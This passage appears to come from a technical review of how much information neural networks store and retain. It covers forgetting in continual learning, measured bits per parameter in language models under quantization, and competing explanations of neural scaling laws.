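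The paper's theory gives an upper bound with a similar shape for a related quantity, the largest distance between a network's old and new activations after the best linear realignment of the new ones. Here the plateau follows from the definition. One allowed realignment sends every new activation to zero, so the distance can never exceed the length of the longest old activation.

The measured plateau is more informative, because Kim and colleagues report that the network still retained useful information about the first task. If new tasks were pushing the first one out of a full memory, we would expect its representation to keep degrading through the remaining 39 tasks. The effect of width doesn't require a storage limit either, because the theory assumes that each new task changes a wider network's weights by a smaller proportion, which is enough to slow the drift.

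Zhu and Jin found a link between forgetting and a falling effective rank in four kinds of network. They trained the networks on Split-MNIST or Split-CIFAR100, using ordinary sequential training, Learning without Forgetting and replay, and measured the rank of the weights and activations. They interpret the collapse in rank as a cause of forgetting, but the same weight updates could produce both the collapse and the forgetting. Forgetting can also occur without any collapse. For example, the one-parameter model f(x) = wx forgets its first task completely, although its activations have rank 1 before and after.

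A falling rank is also an odd sign of a full memory, since it means the activations are using fewer of the available directions. Zhu and Jin argue that a collapsed network can no longer create new directions and so has to overwrite old ones. If so, training has made much of the network's capacity unusable rather than filling it.

### Full memory or the training procedure

The clearest way to separate these explanations is to train the same network on all the tasks together. If it performs well on all of them, it has enough capacity, and any failure under sequential training must have another cause. If joint training also fails, the network may be too small, or the optimiser may have failed to find parameters that work for every task.

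Cheng's results suggest that the training procedure limits retention. The jointly trained hypernetwork performed all five Split-MNIST tasks with fewer than 100,000 parameters, less than half as many as the standard network. Replay is stronger evidence because it keeps a single set of parameters for all tasks. The network uses stored examples during training but not when it classifies a new image. With replay, it reached 85.9% accuracy, which shows that one set of parameters can retain most of what ordinary training loses.

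Ordinary training ends with 18.7% accuracy, close to the 20% a network would get by answering only the last of the five tasks correctly. During the last task, every training image shows one of two digits, so the network can reduce its loss by never choosing the other eight. That would ruin its accuracy on the earlier tasks even if it had plenty of unused capacity.

*On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (Chakraborty and Raghavan, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a network's capacity deteriorates without limit if the tasks keep changing, even with replay, and reports experiments on models with up to 134 million parameters. This doesn't show that the network runs out of room, because the paper defines capacity as a sum of losses over successive stages of training, so a higher value means worse performance. If the loss is 0.1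 at every stage, the sum is 1 after ten stages and 100 after a thousand, even though the model has not become worse. The theorems also assume that each new task changes the data, and through it the loss, by at least a fixed amount.

The bound from Chen and colleagues shows how a learner can run out of memory even when the final function would fit easily. A learner that sees each task once may need far more memory for the evidence than for the function. Returning to the tasks reduces the memory needed without changing the function. Replay can therefore help by supplying evidence that the parameters did not preserve, but the buffer must be large enough to hold that evidence.

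Storage becomes the limit when a learner has to retain enough unrelated information, such as a growing list of the random pixel orders in Permuted-MNIST. Even perfect training and unlimited replay would not remove that limit.

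## What trained models are measured to store and resolve

Random strings are a good test of how much unrelated information a network can store, because no string helps to predict another. Any information a trained model has about one string must therefore be stored in its parameters. Experiments with random strings and invented facts show how close trained models come to the limit set by the number of bits in their parameters. The idea that a network divides its data into small cells, as a covering does, is harder to test, and the evidence for it comes from how quickly error falls as models grow.

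### Measuring storage in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. A language model gives every string a probability p, and arithmetic coding, a compression method, can use the model to write the string in about −log₂ p bits. If the trained model needs only 100 bits for a string from its training set, the other 604 must come from its parameters. The total saving over the training set cannot, on average, exceed the size of the model in bits, because a model of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B training sets.

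Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set until the amount of information the model stored stopped growing. With 16-bit parameters, this plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, and their summary figure is 3.6. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, although its parameters occupy about 110 million bits. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, since gradient descent may miss better settings. Training length also affects how much is stored. With eight million strings, each string appeared only about 256 times in the fixed number of training steps, and the model they examined stored little more than half of its plateau.

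Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with short biographies of invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender carry 47.6 bits, and the name adds a few more. The total counts only the words that state these facts, not the sentences around them. After models had seen each fact 1,000 times, the best of them stored between 2.0 and 2.3 bits per parameter, at sizes from one million to half a billion parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Most of this knowledge was usable, since models fine-tuned on questions about half of the people could answer questions about the other half.

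Later experiments confirm the order of magnitude but not a universal constant. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and obtained 3.95 bits per parameter after 256,000 steps, up from 3.04 after 16,000. They also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each stored between 2.0 and 3.1 bits per parameter, depending on which layers they modified. A larger adapter on a randomly initialised network stored only 0.71. Adding one trainable number that rescaled the network's output raised this to 3.23. The added number could not hold the extra bits itself, but it allowed the network to make confident predictions, which had been impossible however well the adapter was trained.

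In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) appear to find that a transformer's storage can grow much faster than a fixed number of bits per parameter would allow. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the smallest width that could memorise all of them. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, this width grew only logarithmically. In the largest case, the network had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds one vector for each entity and relation.

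Most of the information about the facts must be in the embedding table, which has about 316,000 parameters and grows with the number of entities. Each of the 49,920 objects is one of 16,640 entities, so recording them takes about 700,000 bits, but the 4,617 parameters outside the table hold at most 148,000 bits even at 32 bits each. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. Their criticism that earlier work did too little tuning still holds. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the necessary width grew roughly as the three-quarters power of the number of facts.

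*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a random-label experiment, but did not select the point in training when storage was highest.

| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 3.5 at 16-bit precision, 3.8 at 32-bit |
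| Tan and colleagues | random strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | random strings, adapters on the same small model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, larger datasets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |

### A model with one billion parameters

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a two-gigabyte model with a billion parameters stores 2 to 3.6 billion bits, or 250 to 450 megabytes. The lower figure is enough for about 40 million of the invented biographies, and the higher one for about five million of the random strings. These figures are extrapolations, since neither experiment measured the capacity of a model that large. For the smallest GPT-2, the same range gives 250 to 450 million bits, well below the two billion bits its parameters occupy but far above the budget of 768 balls in Li's argument about growing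 experience.

Models trained in the ordinary way probably store far fewer arbitrary facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies that appeared too rarely to learn, storage of the useful biographies, each seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before each useful biography reduced the drop to a factor of two, so most of the missing capacity was already available. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the capacity for random facts is orders of magnitude below the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge uses much of the space. Inferring a model's size from the facts it has stored, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes for closed models, is therefore risky unless the models compared had similar training.

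Large language models usually train on far more text than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about seven terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes. In their own text experiments, models memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. With larger datasets, the models retained less about each passage and predicted new text better. Exceeding their capacity therefore didn't make these models lose their abilities, at least when they trained on all the data together.

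### Why 16-bit weights store only a few bits

Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained 16-bit weights to 8 bits, a step known as quantization, they found almost no loss, so the finer digits carried practically none of the facts.

Symmetry explains little of the gap, because the freedom to reorder a layer's units accounts for only about a thousandth of the layer's bits. The gap more likely arises because many nearby weight settings compute almost the same function, and because training by small, noisy steps cannot control digits that hardly affect the loss. If a weight can move by a tenth of its range without effect, it can contribute only about log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits.

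Rounding weights to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter in the models of Allen-Zhu and Li, although a model that stores 2 bits per parameter should in principle fit into 4-bit weights. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) compared rounding after training with training at low precision from the start. The table gives their results, in bits per parameter, for a model with 27 million parameters. Training ended with a short period of falling learning rate. "Ternary" weights take only three values, except in the embedding and output layers, which kept 4 bits.

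| Precision | Rounded after training | Trained at that precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67 to 1.71 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.12 to 0.17 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0 | 0.41 |

The last column shows that good 4-bit settings exist, but rounding after training did not produce them. Moving each weight to the nearest permitted value failed, and so did the GPTQ method, which also adjusts the remaining weights to preserve each layer's output. The bit limit applies to the best possible setting, so it cannot be used to predict how rounding will affect a particular network. Rounding to 4 bits also harmed verbatim recall of real text. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), it removed nearly three quarters of the memorised passages from a model with 410 million parameters, while 8-bit rounding had almost no effect.

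A model's measured bits can fall without it losing facts. Under a more common schedule, with a long decline in the learning rate, the ternary model gained measured capacity and then lost most of it, ending at 0.16 bits per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the drop to the model's predictions of birth month, which became extremely confident but remained no better than chance. The formula adds up the losses on all attributes, so if the loss on a wrong month is 30 bits instead of 3.6, it cancels 26 bits of correct knowledge about the same person. The model's other predictions had not changed, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge it actually lost.

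Low precision can also slow learning without reducing the number of facts a model can store. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, simulated training with 4-bit multiplications while keeping the stored weights at 32 bits. The models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to learn invented biographies, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. Their losses on held-out text were only 0.5% and 2% higher.

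### Dividing a surface into cells

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, link a network's number of parameters to how finely it can resolve a smooth function, which can't be inferred from how much random data it stores. Suppose that the data, as the network represents them, lie on a surface of dimension k and volume 1, and that N parameters divide it into N equal cells. Each cell has volume 1/N, so its side is N^(−1/k). This is the volume law for covering numbers, solved for the resolution given the number of cells.

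If the network outputs a constant in each cell, its error is proportional to the side, and the squared error falls as N^(−2/k). A ReLU network can instead fit a sloping plane. Its error then comes only from the curvature of the target and is proportional to the square of the side. The squared error falls as

(N^(−1/k))^4 = N^(−4/k).

A language model's loss should fall at the same rate towards the minimum set by the unpredictability of text, because a small error in the model's scores adds loss in proportion to the square of that error. For k = 40, doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.1), which reduces it by about 7%. Halving the error takes 1,024 times as many parameters.

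A deep network can produce many more flat pieces than it has parameters, so the argument isn't a proof. Sharma and Kaplan reply that the network cannot adjust all the pieces independently. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the encoding bound supports their reply, because the worst-case squared error over all functions with two bounded derivatives cannot fall faster than N^(−4/k). A particular target may be much easier to approximate, so they predict an exponent of at least 4/k, and exactly 4/k for a typical function.

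### How the prediction fared

The clearest tests used artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks of many sizes to imitate a fixed random network with between 2 and 19 inputs, and measured the exponent α of the power law by which the loss fell as the networks grew. They estimated the dimension k separately, from distances between neighbouring activations in the last hidden layer. 4/α was close to k for all the input sizes. Replacing the squared error with other powers of the error also changed α as predicted.

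In one experiment, the target was the sum of the outputs of three random networks, each with three separate inputs. The activations had about nine dimensions, but the loss fell as if there were only three. Covering a nine-dimensional unit cube at a resolution of 0.1 takes about a billion cells, while a three-dimensional one takes about a thousand. A network that can treat the three parts separately needs only three sets of a thousand cells, so the covering number of the inputs can greatly overstate the difficulty of a task.

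For language, the prediction is hard to check because the estimated dimension depends strongly on the sample. An earlier study of GPT-style models found α ≈ 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a GPT-2 model, which satisfies the inequality but is far from equality. Vectors from a single passage gave about 7. Mabrok's peak estimates of 19 to 22 for models of similar size would imply an exponent of at least 0.18, more than twice the observed one. These measurements can neither confirm nor refute the theory.

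The exponent is also uncertain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the rule α = 2/k to derive the dimension k from the exponent α. The older exponent gives a dimension of 26.3, but the exponent from the later Chinchilla study, which matched the amount of training data to model size, gives only 5.7.

| Source of the exponent | α | Dimension if α = 2/k | Dimension if α = 4/k |
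|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 26.3 | 52.6 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | about 0.35 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* attributes the difference to undertrained large models in the older study. The two studies also fitted different formulas. Only the Chinchilla formula includes a constant for the loss that no model can remove, and the cell argument requires that constant.

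Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, prove error bounds for transformers in which the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than its number of coordinates. They report that the theory predicts how language models scale with model size and data. However, they assume only that the target function is Lipschitz, and a smoother target would change the predicted exponents.

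*Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) extends the theory to transformers that map one function to another, such as the initial state of a wave to its later state. In experiments on two standard equations for fluids and waves, error fell as the amount of data grew, at rates that depended on the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, as the theory predicted. The theory's bounds are also only upper limits on the error, so a trained network may do better.

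### Other explanations of the same curves

None of these experiments counts the cells, and a power law can arise without a surface. Suppose language consists of separate patterns, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.1), and a model with N parameters learns the N most common. The patterns it misses have a total frequency proportional to N^(−0.1), which is the same curve as for a surface with k = 40. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes explanations based on power laws in the data as the mainstream view.

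*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws for transformers trained on random walks through graphs. The data are sequences of discrete tokens with no obvious underlying surface, so according to the paper, the cell argument doesn't apply. A network could still map the tokens to activations near a low-dimensional surface, but using the argument would then require an explanation of where that surface comes from.

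A third explanation starts from interference between features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, study models that represent many more features than they have coordinates. The average squared overlap between random directions is one divided by the width, and the loss in their toy model is also inversely proportional to the width. If depth grows in step with width, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so the loss should fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent is close to the Chinchilla exponent, and its derivation involves no intrinsic dimension.

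Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models and fitted a width exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this evidence concerns the output layer and doesn't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. In the toy model, the exponent changes if feature frequencies fall steeply enough.

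*Neural Scaling Universality* goes further and proposes that the exponents depend only on generic properties, such as the way language models turn scores into probabilities, and that different data change only the constants in front. This conflicts with the cell argument, in which the exponent depends on k. In the experiments with random networks, the exponent changed with the number of inputs, which counts against a fixed exponent for networks in general. The question remains open for language models, because researchers cannot set the dimension of natural text the way they can set a random network's number of inputs.
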